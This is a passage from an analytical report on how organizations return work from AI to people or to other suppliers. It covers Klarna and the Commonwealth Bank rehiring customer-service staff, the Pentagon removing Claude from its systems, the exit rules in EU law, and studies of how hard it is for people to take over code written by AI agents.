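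Klarna's staffing equivalents are rough. The launch figures imply that one agent handles about 3,300 conversations a month. In mid-2025, according to OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski said the chatbot was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, which had previously taken about 800 people. That is only about 1,600 errands per person. An errand may be a bigger unit than a conversation, but Klarna's figures don't show whether it is.

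Siemiatkowski explained the change of course in the same May 2025 Bloomberg interview, saying that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when it organized customer service, that the result was "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna began with two freelance agents in what he called an "Uber type of setup". They could choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, and their pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. The company wanted students, professionals and entrepreneurs for the pilot, and it also recruited among its own customers.

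Klarna hoped that these freelancers would eventually replace its outsourced agents, so they would take over mainly from other people, not from the chatbot. The chatbot was still handling two-thirds of all inquiries that month, CX Dive reported, which was the same share as at launch. By November 2025, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved the company about $60 million, according to CXM (2025).

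In February 2026 Siemiatkowski described a split in which everyone gets quick, cheap answers from AI, while human help becomes a "VIP experience" open to anyone who wants it. Although he said customers were very satisfied with the new agents, he gave no sign of wanting less AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected Klarna's own staff to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 through voluntary departures. In November 2026 Klarna gave a small group of users a new AI assistant that also helps with returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes.

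Nearly all of these figures come from Klarna, which had a commercial interest throughout in how they were received. It listed its shares in New York in September 2025, and it was addressing both investors who wanted to hear about savings and customers who wanted to hear about human service. The same week that Siemiatkowski promised more human service, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left. Klarna may have improved the human part of its service, but by its own figures it didn't move a noticeable share of the work from AI back to people.

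### The Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank told Australia's Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line, as American Banker reported in *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bot sorted incoming calls and dealt with simple queries. The bank expected it to cut calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased, according to The Market Online's *'Not redundant'* (2025). In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the Finance Sector Union said that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

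The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. By August 21, after a three-week review, the bank had dropped the 45 cuts. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank conceded workloads had increased, and that its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologized to staff. In *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, Crozier (2025) reported that the bank blamed an initial assessment that "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

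The bot may still have worked well. If it handled 2,000 calls a week but total demand grew by more than that, the staff would have been busier than before. The plan would look doubtful even if the forecast had been right. In a 38-hour week, 45 full-time employees work 1,710 hours, so 2,000 calls would have to take about 50 minutes each to occupy them all. At a more ordinary ten minutes per call, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people. The bank may have been counting on other savings to justify the rest of the 45 redundancies.

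The bank could easily reverse its decision because the staff had not yet left. It let them stay in their current roles, move elsewhere in the bank, or leave voluntarily, so it did not have to recruit or train anyone. It did pay for overtime, the dispute and any buyouts, though no total seems to be public. Workers also spent weeks not knowing whether they would be able to pay their bills, the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, told The Nightly. A few months later, the bank would have had to hire new people to reverse the cuts. The period between announcing a job cut and carrying it out therefore gives a company an inexpensive chance to change course, provided that the AI system is already taking real calls and someone is checking the results.

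### Why the way back was short

A company can adapt a service desk to machines only so far, because its customers are people. A chatbot has to write messages that customers can read, so a human agent who takes over the conversation can read them too. A voice bot uses the same telephone line as a human agent. Case records consist largely of what customers asked and what answers they got, in ordinary language. An organization gets much of this compatibility with human agents without giving anything up, whereas a warehouse owner who wants aisles that people can walk down has to give up storage space.

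Both companies also sent customers to staff every day. Klarna's chatbot passed questions it couldn't answer to staff, and the bank's bot sorted calls partly to get them to the right person. Staff therefore still needed a working interface, current instructions and permission to act on accounts. If an AI system issued refunds through software that had no staff interface, an employee could read the whole conversation but couldn't issue the refund.

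Because the companies had rebuilt so little, each could also choose between AI and people separately for each kind of question. If AI is cheaper for balance inquiries and people are better at disputed payments, a company has no reason to move both to AI or both to people. Klarna made this kind of choice when it promised a person to anyone who asks, so it didn't have to convert the whole desk.

The labor market also made it easier to bring people back. Economists call a market thick when it has so many buyers and sellers that each can quickly find a suitable match. Customer service has a thick labor market, partly because outsourcing companies employ agents and move them between clients. When Klarna needed fewer agents, these companies could move them to other clients, and a company that needs more agents can draw on the same pool. An agent's general skills therefore keep much of their value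 outside any one firm, as the printing press does when a second publisher is nearby.

An agent from another company knows how to calm an angry caller but not why Klarna has declined a purchase or how its refunds work. This knowledge of Klarna is an example of human asset specificity, and much of it is lost when staff leave. Recruiting customers was a clever way to reduce the loss, since they had learned the product by using it, at no cost to Klarna. Siemiatkowski said they know the company "in and out". But customers see only their own side of a transaction and would still need to learn the company's internal rules.

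A thick market also depends on what other firms do. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20 percent had reduced agent numbers because of AI, while most said that headcount was steady. A company that wanted agents back at that point could find them easily. In a later release, Gartner (2026) reported that 31 percent had made or were planning AI-related layoffs of frontline staff by the first quarter of 2027. If many firms cut at once, experienced agents will be plentiful at first. After some years they will have found other occupations, and fewer beginners will have replaced them, especially if AI has taken over the easy questions that beginners used to learn on. Each firm that automates would then make it a little harder for the others to go back to human agents.

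Both reversals were small. Klarna started with two freelancers, and the bank kept 45 people it already had. Klarna estimates that it would need more than 800 extra agents if it switched off its chatbot. That would be a large increase even for a company with a few thousand outsourced agents, but it would mainly require hiring and training rather than new equipment.

### How often firms rehire after cutting jobs for AI

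Surveys from 2026 suggest that reversals are common, but their estimates vary widely. For *AI-led layoffs* (2026), Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Among organizations that had cut jobs because of AI, 36 percent had since rehired for more than half of the roles, and another 33 percent for between a quarter and a half. About 70 percent had done so within six months. A third of respondents said their organization had lost critical skills.

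Careerminds, which sells services to companies that are laying people off, describes its own results loosely. It claims in a heading that 75 percent of organizations found that the cuts cost more than they saved. But only 31 percent said that bringing roles back had cost more than the savings, while 42 percent broke even and 27 percent came out ahead. Careerminds also writes that Klarna, the report's main example, refilled the roles lost when its headcount fell from 5,500 to 3,400. But Klarna reported that its headcount at the end of 2025 was 49 percent below its late 2022 level, so those jobs did not come back.

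The answers still allow a rough estimate of the reversal cost. The median respondent broke even, and most firms that rehired did so within six months. Bringing a role back therefore typically cost about as much as the firm had saved while the role was empty, which can hardly be more than half a year's pay. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a one-off cost of half a year's pay equals 5 percent of pay a year. By the reversion rule for lasting changes in cost, such a firm should return to people once AI costs about 5 percent more than they do. The estimate relies on people's recollections and covers only firms that went back, so it probably leaves out those for which returning was too expensive.

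In *The AI hiring paradox*, the staffing firm Robert Half reported that three in ten employers had eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back, based on a survey of more than 2,000 hiring managers. If this means three in ten of all employers, it is hard to reconcile with Gartner's finding that only two in ten customer service leaders had cut agents because of AI, since customer service is one of the fields most exposed to it. TechSpot's August 2026 round-up of such studies gives a figure of roughly a third, but only for companies that had tried to replace workers with AI, and it includes those that only regretted the attempt.

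Robert Half also asked Canadian managers why they had refilled positions, and let them choose more than one reason. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that 38 percent said AI needed more supervision than expected, and 36 percent said the role required knowledge of the organization that AI could not replace. But 38 percent cited increased demand, and a company that hires for that reason has not necessarily reversed an earlier decision.

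Employee records give a much lower number than the surveys. *Layoff Boomerangs*, by the workforce analytics company Visier, examined records of 2.4 million employees at 142 large organizations and found that employers rehired about 5.3 percent of the people they laid off. The records run from 2018 to 2024, and the rate counts people who came back within 15 months, according to the news aggregator Briefly's summary. The records cover layoffs for any reason and end before most of the cuts that companies attributed to AI. Axios reported in *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) that Andrea Derler of Visier said the rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had risen recently, for reasons that were hard to determine.

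Visier counted individuals who returned, whereas the surveys covered roles, which a firm can fill with anyone. Both findings could be accurate if firms often restore a job but seldom get the same person back. They would then recover the general skill from the labor market but lose what the previous employee had learned about the firm. Visier found that high performers, managers and people with 10 to 15 years of service were the most likely to return, as one would expect if firms try hardest to recover knowledge they can't hire elsewhere. This is weak evidence, however, because good performers are in demand everywhere.

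Employees who returned cost little more than before. They came back after just under six months on average, with a 5 percent raise compared with 2 percent for colleagues who had stayed. Visier estimated that this difference cost the finance industry $19 million in 2024, or about $3,000 for each of some 6,000 people. The figure leaves out severance and lost output, which are probably larger.

Returning workers may also end up worse off. The research firm Forrester expects companies to reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, often by hiring abroad or at much lower pay, according to The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. If that forecast is right, a thick labor market makes it cheap for firms to return to human staff partly at the workers' expense. Hiring on these terms would also lower the yearly cost of human work, giving firms more reason to return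 to it.

Some of these reversals never involved a working AI system. The Forrester analyst J. P. Gownder told PropertyCasualty360 (2026) that when his firm asks companies whether they have a mature AI application ready to do the jobs they are cutting, nine times out of ten they say no. Other companies may have attributed layoffs to AI because that sounded better than weak sales. A company that lays people off in the hope of automating their work, then rehires when the software doesn't arrive, has corrected a bad forecast. Its experience shows how easily it can find staff, but not how hard it would be to return work to people after software had done it for years.

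## Removing Claude from the US military's classified systems

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank kept their AI systems, but the US Department of Defense had to give one up. On February 27, 2026, the government ordered it to remove Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, from all its systems. On October 5, a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Most of the work went to other AI models, so this was supplier switching, with a small and perhaps temporary amount of reversion. The removal still forced the department to find out what it had built around Claude and how much of that a rival model or a person could use.

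### From approval to ban

In November 2024, Anthropic, the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to intelligence and defense agencies in a hosting environment certified for classified information (Genbeta, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). For more than a year, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI became the second to agree terms for classified use, shortly before the ban.

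Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon began insisting on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave some, including the Defense Department, six months to do so. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of national security systems. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

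The department's deadline moved twice, so how late it finished depends on which date is used. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the changes. Hegseth's six months ended on August 27. In early March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, which ran to September 2. On April 2 she reissued the memo almost word for word, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. The Pentagon's statement came 39 days after August 27 and six days after September 29, though the department may have stopped using Claude a little before the statement.

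The courts disagreed about the ban while the department was carrying it out. On August 27 the California court ruled the designation illegal, but noted that the department could choose another AI supplier. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

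### Two accounts of Maven

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analyzing intelligence and selecting targets, was one of the main places where the military used Claude. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the move off Anthropic was complete and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

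The BBC's sources, most of them anonymous, contradicted Michael. According to Genbeta, which summarized the BBC's report, former defense officials and contractors said the military had used Claude until late September for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran. Genbeta adds that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Accounts of the BBC's report differ on the reason for the delay in removing Claude. Genbeta writes that nobody has explained it, whereas 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

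If Michael was right, earlier reports suggest that Maven could have moved between roughly late April and July. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic tools in use in Iran operations (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Three days later a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that his service would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)).

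Both accounts could be partly true if the department offered a replacement in Maven by the summer while some analysts kept running older workflows on Claude. Michael would then have counted the work as moved once people could do it on another model. But he said all of it had moved, and he had an obvious interest in describing a smooth exit. His 90 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to systems, users or queries. The former officials may have relied on what colleagues told them.

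The exit also may not have covered every Anthropic product for the whole period. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### What staff and contractors had to redo

Replacing the model itself was the quick part. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a person close to Palantir called it "simple" to take one model out and install another. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, explained that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and worked much like a chatbot, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. The existing software could therefore stay, but engineers still had to remove each link between Claude and the software or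 data it drew on, and connect a replacement.

Air Force Times reported in March that Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to remove Claude. Some parts probably needed more rebuilding than others, because ordinary code can keep running without the tool that wrote it, while prompts tuned to Claude may not work as well with the model that replaces it.

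Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff put off the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. Unless another model could run those workflows, each one they finished during the notice period added to what they would have to replace.

Users also had to change their habits, because their knowledge of Claude's weaknesses was a case of human asset specificity. The staff who knew Claude best and had built the most around it had the most to relearn. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its successor made different ones.

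Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. A company may buy software from a vendor whose own supplier sends requests to an Anthropic model. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors in a notice dated July 9 to report every use by August 1 and remove it by September 1. Some had received an earlier notice, but the others had 23 days to search their systems.

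Davies issued her second memo on April 2, and the Air Force took 49 days to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. By July 9, more than half of the 180 days had passed. Some of that time went to passing orders down the hierarchy, so the length of the exit overstates the time the technical work required.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. On the day of Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the agency that manages federal purchasing suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform. Claude was gone from the Treasury within about a week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Civilian agencies faced the same ban as the military, so the difference in speed probably depended on how much each had built around Claude and how easily it could get an approved substitute. But blocking access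 shows only that people stopped using Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude and then told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it didn't yet know how much of its work depended on Claude.

### Security approval as a specific asset

Security approvals were the hardest part of the arrangement to speed up with money. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the government separately authorized Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new Claude model before anyone can use it in operations.

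These approvals don't transfer to OpenAI or Google, and they are worth little to Anthropic outside the US government because only government agencies require them. Both sides had sunk time and money into an asset that lost most of its value when the relationship ended. In Teece's terms, Claude and its approvals were co-specialized, because the military couldn't use the model on classified networks without the approvals, and the approvals were useless without the model.

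The department could still keep some of what it had learned from approving Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, evaluators give a new model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. The same prompts can test a rival's model, so an organization that retests at every upgrade, rather than approving a model once and accepting later versions unexamined, already has much of what it needs to switch suppliers.

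In March, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor spoke only of months. By the Pentagon's account, the whole exit took a little over seven months from the first announcement, more than four months less than the low end of Saunders's range.

Saunders was describing the replacement of an entire system, but much of the Pentagon's work involved putting a new model into an already approved platform. Anthropic's competitors had also started before the ban, when xAI had already agreed terms and OpenAI and Google were in talks about classified work. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The seven months therefore don't include all the time the competitors' approval took.

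The department also reviews its own suppliers, so its leaders could prioritize these reviews. A hospital that needs a regulator's approval for a new diagnostic model can't set the regulator's priorities. An office can also stop using Claude before its replacement is approved, by doing without or working more slowly, so the October statement doesn't establish that every new system had passed certification by then.

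Davies allowed exemptions for cases in which the department couldn't find a substitute in time. Only she could grant them, and only for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Units had to submit a plan for managing the risk with each request. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that exemptions could extend past the six months "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". The rule usefully makes each unit that wants an exemption show why it can't stop using Claude. The requests would have been even more informative if units had also had to show why people couldn't do the work.

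Some people also held back because the order might not last. One federal chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement, and contractors debated whether to move quickly to a rival or remove Claude in a way they could reverse. A contractor that rebuilt its software in April could have had to pay again if Anthropic had won in both courts. Dixit's model describes this value of waiting. By the same reasoning, a supplier that wants to keep a customer gains from any doubt about whether the customer's decision is final.

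### Where people took the work back

There is little evidence of people taking over Claude's work. In March a Pentagon official told Air Force Times that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do by hand what Claude had done for them, including searching large datasets. The official called the shift away from Claude wasteful. It is not known how many people did this manual work, for how long, or with how many errors. It was probably temporary, since the department was already seeking other models.

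The example still shows what made a return possible. Staff could open the data in a spreadsheet and knew what to look for. They had worked without Claude until 2024 at the earliest, so few are likely to have forgotten how. Claude had been added to software that people already used, so nobody had to restore an old system. The reversal cost for such a query was close to zero, but each query took extra hours. In the reversion rule, those hours count toward h, the yearly cost of doing the work with people.

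For other tasks, h may have been too high to consider. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day in the war with Iran, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. If one analyst needed two days per target, matching that pace by hand would occupy 2,000 trained analysts at any moment. Montgomery was describing AI in general, not just Claude, so the figures indicate only the scale of the problem.

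More analysts might still not be enough. The interval between strikes could be under four hours, he said, and an assessment that arrives two days later is useless if the target has moved. Williamson's temporal specificity usually concerns a supplier who must deliver on time. Here it applies to the method of working, because a commander who plans operations around getting answers within hours has made a plan that only works with machines, even if human analysts could use the same equipment equally well. The commander could return the analysis to people only by slowing operations, and no public evidence shows the department trying that.

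The ban covered one company's products while three competitors were trying to replace that company, so commanders had little reason to find out how their staff would work without language models. Testing this would have required the department to lose all its language models at once.

### Several models instead of one

Michael told reporters in September that depending on a single model was a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. On August 31 the department had added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, which is meant for more than three million people. The platform had started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said the aim was an architecture that "prevents AI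 vendor lock".

Approving a second supplier in advance gets the slow reviews done before anyone needs them and makes the customer less exposed to hold-up. But it requires reviewing every supplier and every new version, and learning each model's weaknesses. This is probably worthwhile for the Pentagon. A small agency with a few dozen users may do better to keep its prompts and test cases in order and accept a slower switch.

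However, access to several models doesn't make work portable between them. The military version of ChatGPT includes "custom GPTs", assistants that users set up for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. If staff build hundreds of these, that work will be specific to OpenAI, as their colleagues' work was to Claude, even though Gemini and Grok are available on the same platform. To avoid this, they would have to record each task's instructions and expected results outside any supplier's product and occasionally run the task on a second model.

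A less capable platform is also easier to leave. One official complained to Vincent that they had no programming interface to GenAI.mil and no way to build agents there, and estimated that four hours of work on government systems would take 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. Bringing that speed to the office would require the kind of connections that engineers had to take apart in the classified systems.

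Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. In March, a contractor had told Air Force Times that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models had changed between the two remarks, and both accounts are anecdotal. If Michael was right, the switch left some users better off, and they had been reluctant to switch partly because they hadn't tried the alternatives.

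Having several suppliers also protects a customer less if they all take the same position. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But that same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would push for the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar ones, Ma reported. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms and then added limits on surveillance after a backlash. A customer whose suppliers all object to the same use must either give up that use or have people who can do the work.

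Some managers are also making people less able to work without any model. One official told Vincent that nobody on the official's own team may bring work to the office without running it through AI at least once. The rule is meant to make staff learn a new skill. The team could still practise doing the whole task unaided now and then, but the rule gives them no reason to.

### What EU law requires of an exit

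The Pentagon had seven months to stop using Claude because the model kept working. Its copies ran on government and contractor systems, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not alter them or switch them off once they were installed. The appeals judges nevertheless gave weight to the danger of constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That danger is more obvious for customers that reach a model over the internet, since the supplier can end the service at any time. Two European Union laws give such customers some protection.

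The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside digital service that supports a critical or important function, which would include a hosted AI model that screens payments. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients, and must test its exit plan sufficiently and review it periodically. Article 30 also requires the contract to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves.

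Article 28 requires firms to plan to transfer the services and their data to other providers or "reincorporate them in-house". Here "them" refers to the digital services and the data, so a bank that ran an AI model on its own computers would have brought the service in-house without giving any of the work to a person. Article 28 also requires contingency measures to keep the business going, for which a bank could choose either clerks with paper forms or a second model. DORA also allows firms to use several suppliers but does not require it.

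The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud services in every industry and puts most of the duties on the provider. The notice period for switching is at most two months, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the switch. If that isn't technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months. From January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, although the Act still allows early termination penalties. The Pentagon's exit would have been far too slow for the normal timetable but within the extended one. However, the Act deals mainly with getting data and software out of the old service, and it doesn't speed up the security reviews or retraining that a customer needs for the new one.

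Article 25 of the Data Act lets a departing customer move to another provider or its own computing infrastructure, or have its data erased. A company that wanted to return the work to people could first use these rights to retrieve its records. Where no common standard for the service exists, Article 30 requires the provider to export the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". A spreadsheet that a clerk could open would qualify, but so would a format that only a programmer could read.

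Both laws therefore make it easier to switch suppliers, but neither requires a way to return the work to people. DORA comes closer because it requires a tested plan for keeping a critical function going, and a supervisor could reasonably ask what happens if a replacement model also fails. But on the wording alone, a bank could meet its exit duty by rehearsing a move from one fraud-screening model to another, even if none of its staff could still judge a suspicious payment unaided.

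## Codebases and data stores organized for AI agents

Some Pentagon staff could go back to their spreadsheets when they lost Claude. But if AI agents have written a program from the first line, people have no earlier way of working on it to go back to. Programmers can still read its code, since agents use the same programming languages as people. How hard it would be for them to take over depends on how the files are arranged, how much there is to read, and whether anyone understands the program.

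*Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall. Engineers still approved the AI-generated code.

### A repository arranged for Codex

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a software product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, had to write every line, including the tests and documentation. The team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository (the store for a program's files and their change history). Five months later, the repository held about a million lines. By then, a team of three engineers, later seven, had given Codex its tasks and merged about 1,500 pull requests (proposed code changes), and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it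 by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

The engineers organized the repository primarily for Codex to read. An agent can use only what it can look up while it works, so they recorded decisions made in chat threads as text files in the repository. They first tried one long instruction file, AGENTS.md, but it left the model less room for the task and the code, and its rules soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents for a documentation folder. The folder contains design documents, product specifications, a list of known weaknesses, and work plans with logs of progress and decisions.

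Automated checks enforce much of this arrangement. The team split each part of the product into fixed layers, from data definitions up to the screens, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Linters, programs that inspect code without running it, reject any change that breaks this rule. Other checks cover names, file sizes, and whether the documentation is current and cross-linked. The error messages include instructions that Codex can follow to fix the problem.

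Codex also copies the patterns it finds in the code, including poor ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and scheduled Codex to search for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Another scheduled agent looks for documents that no longer match the code.

Much of this would help a human maintainer too. New colleagues need to know why a program works as it does, and they usually ask whoever wrote it. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents. One complained that such knowledge passes by word of mouth and that a model has no way to ask for it. OpenAI's engineers had to write it down for that reason. A human successor would need the same notes because, as *Agentic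 process evidence* points out, no colleague is left to question once an agent's session ends. The layers and linters would also keep working without Codex.

Other parts would be no use to people, or would add to their work. Without the cleanup agents, people would have to do a job that once took the team a fifth of its week. In the reversion rule, this raises h, the yearly cost of human work, not the one-off reversal cost. The team also had Codex write its own versions of some public library functions, because an agent could inspect and change them more easily. A new programmer may know the public library but would have to learn OpenAI's version. Lopopolo concedes that the code doesn't always suit human taste. It only has to be correct, maintainable and readable for later runs of the agent.

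The biggest obstacle is probably the amount of code. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. Each engineer merged an average of 3.5 pull requests a day, or more than 2,300 lines, which would take almost eight hours to read at an assumed 300 lines an hour. That would have left no time for other work, and the team made human review optional. If seven engineers had to take over, they would need about 12 weeks to read everything once at that speed. They could skip some of it, since the million lines include documentation and internal tools, but they would need more than one reading to understand the rest.

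Such a takeover remains untested, because people never edited the code. Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks who was not part of the experiment, points out in *Harness Engineering* that the checks protect the internal quality of the code, but she finds no explanation of how the team verified that the product does what it should. She also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Lopopolo himself writes that the team doesn't yet know how well the structure will hold up over years.

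### Inheriting code from an AI system

Programmers learn how code works by writing it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much of this knowledge is missing when a chatbot helps to write the code. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each solved one small Java task alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then inserted errors into both solutions and into a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants, who hadn't known about this test in advance, to find them. The times per error below come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences in skill and task.

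| Code | Errors found | Average time searching | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The chatbot cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15. Participants spent half a minute longer looking for errors, which is small compared with that saving, but they also missed more errors. Those who used most of the chatbot's code unchanged and pasted the task description into their prompts were slower to find errors.

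These participants had at least asked for the code and fitted it in themselves within the previous few hours. Engineers who merge thousands of agent-written lines a day without reading them are closer to the people who had never seen the code, who took 2.7 times as long per error as they did with their own code. The gap could be quite different for a large program, since each of these tasks required only a single function.

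In a study by Balepur and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues summarize, 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Afterwards, the agent users knew much less than the chatbot users about what was in their own code and what it was for. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the agent users did better at first, but most of their lead disappeared on a later task that they had to do without the agent.

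None of this shows that AI-written code is harder for another developer to take over than human-written code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Echoes of AI*. In the first phase of their experiment, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 other developers, most of them professionals, each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

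Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to extend it, compared with 173 for those who inherited unassisted code. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time. The data are compatible with anything from AI-assisted code saving the next developer 90 minutes to it adding 38. The quality of the extended code didn't differ significantly. Borg and colleagues had wanted at least 128 people in this phase and acknowledge that 75 were too few to detect small or moderate effects.

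The experiment therefore makes a large penalty unlikely, but only for small pieces of code, because the median first-phase solution added fewer than 170 lines. The researchers also collected their data in late 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, before agents were common, so a person had usually overseen the writing of each solution.

Oertel and colleagues found that people understood code a chatbot had written for them less well than code they had written themselves. Borg and colleagues did not find a disadvantage from using AI, but in their second phase every developer was new to the code. Both results make sense if AI-assisted code is about as easy to take over as any code written by a stranger, and the organization loses out because it no longer employs anyone who wrote the code. Staff who write a program gain specific knowledge of it that the company can use later, and an organization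 whose agents write everything never builds up that knowledge. Unlike the fading skills in the models of delegation, this lack of knowledge affects excellent programmers too.

### How agent-written code ages

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files that agents had created with 508 that people had created in the same 100 public software projects. Over at least six months, the agents' files received 1,543 later changes and the human files 1,695. About 12 percent of the changes to the agents' files fixed bugs, compared with 17 percent for the human files. The agents' files may have changed less because they were sound, but Sawada and colleagues caution that developers may have avoided code they found hard to understand, or that some of the files were not in active use.

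The researchers attributed 83 percent of the changes to the agents' files to people. This suggests that human takeover is already routine, but the true human share is probably lower, and the share that people made without any AI help is probably lower still. The researchers identified agents by the account names on the changes. Codex's name doesn't appear there, so they excluded files it had created, but any later change it made to another agent's file under a developer's account would count as human.

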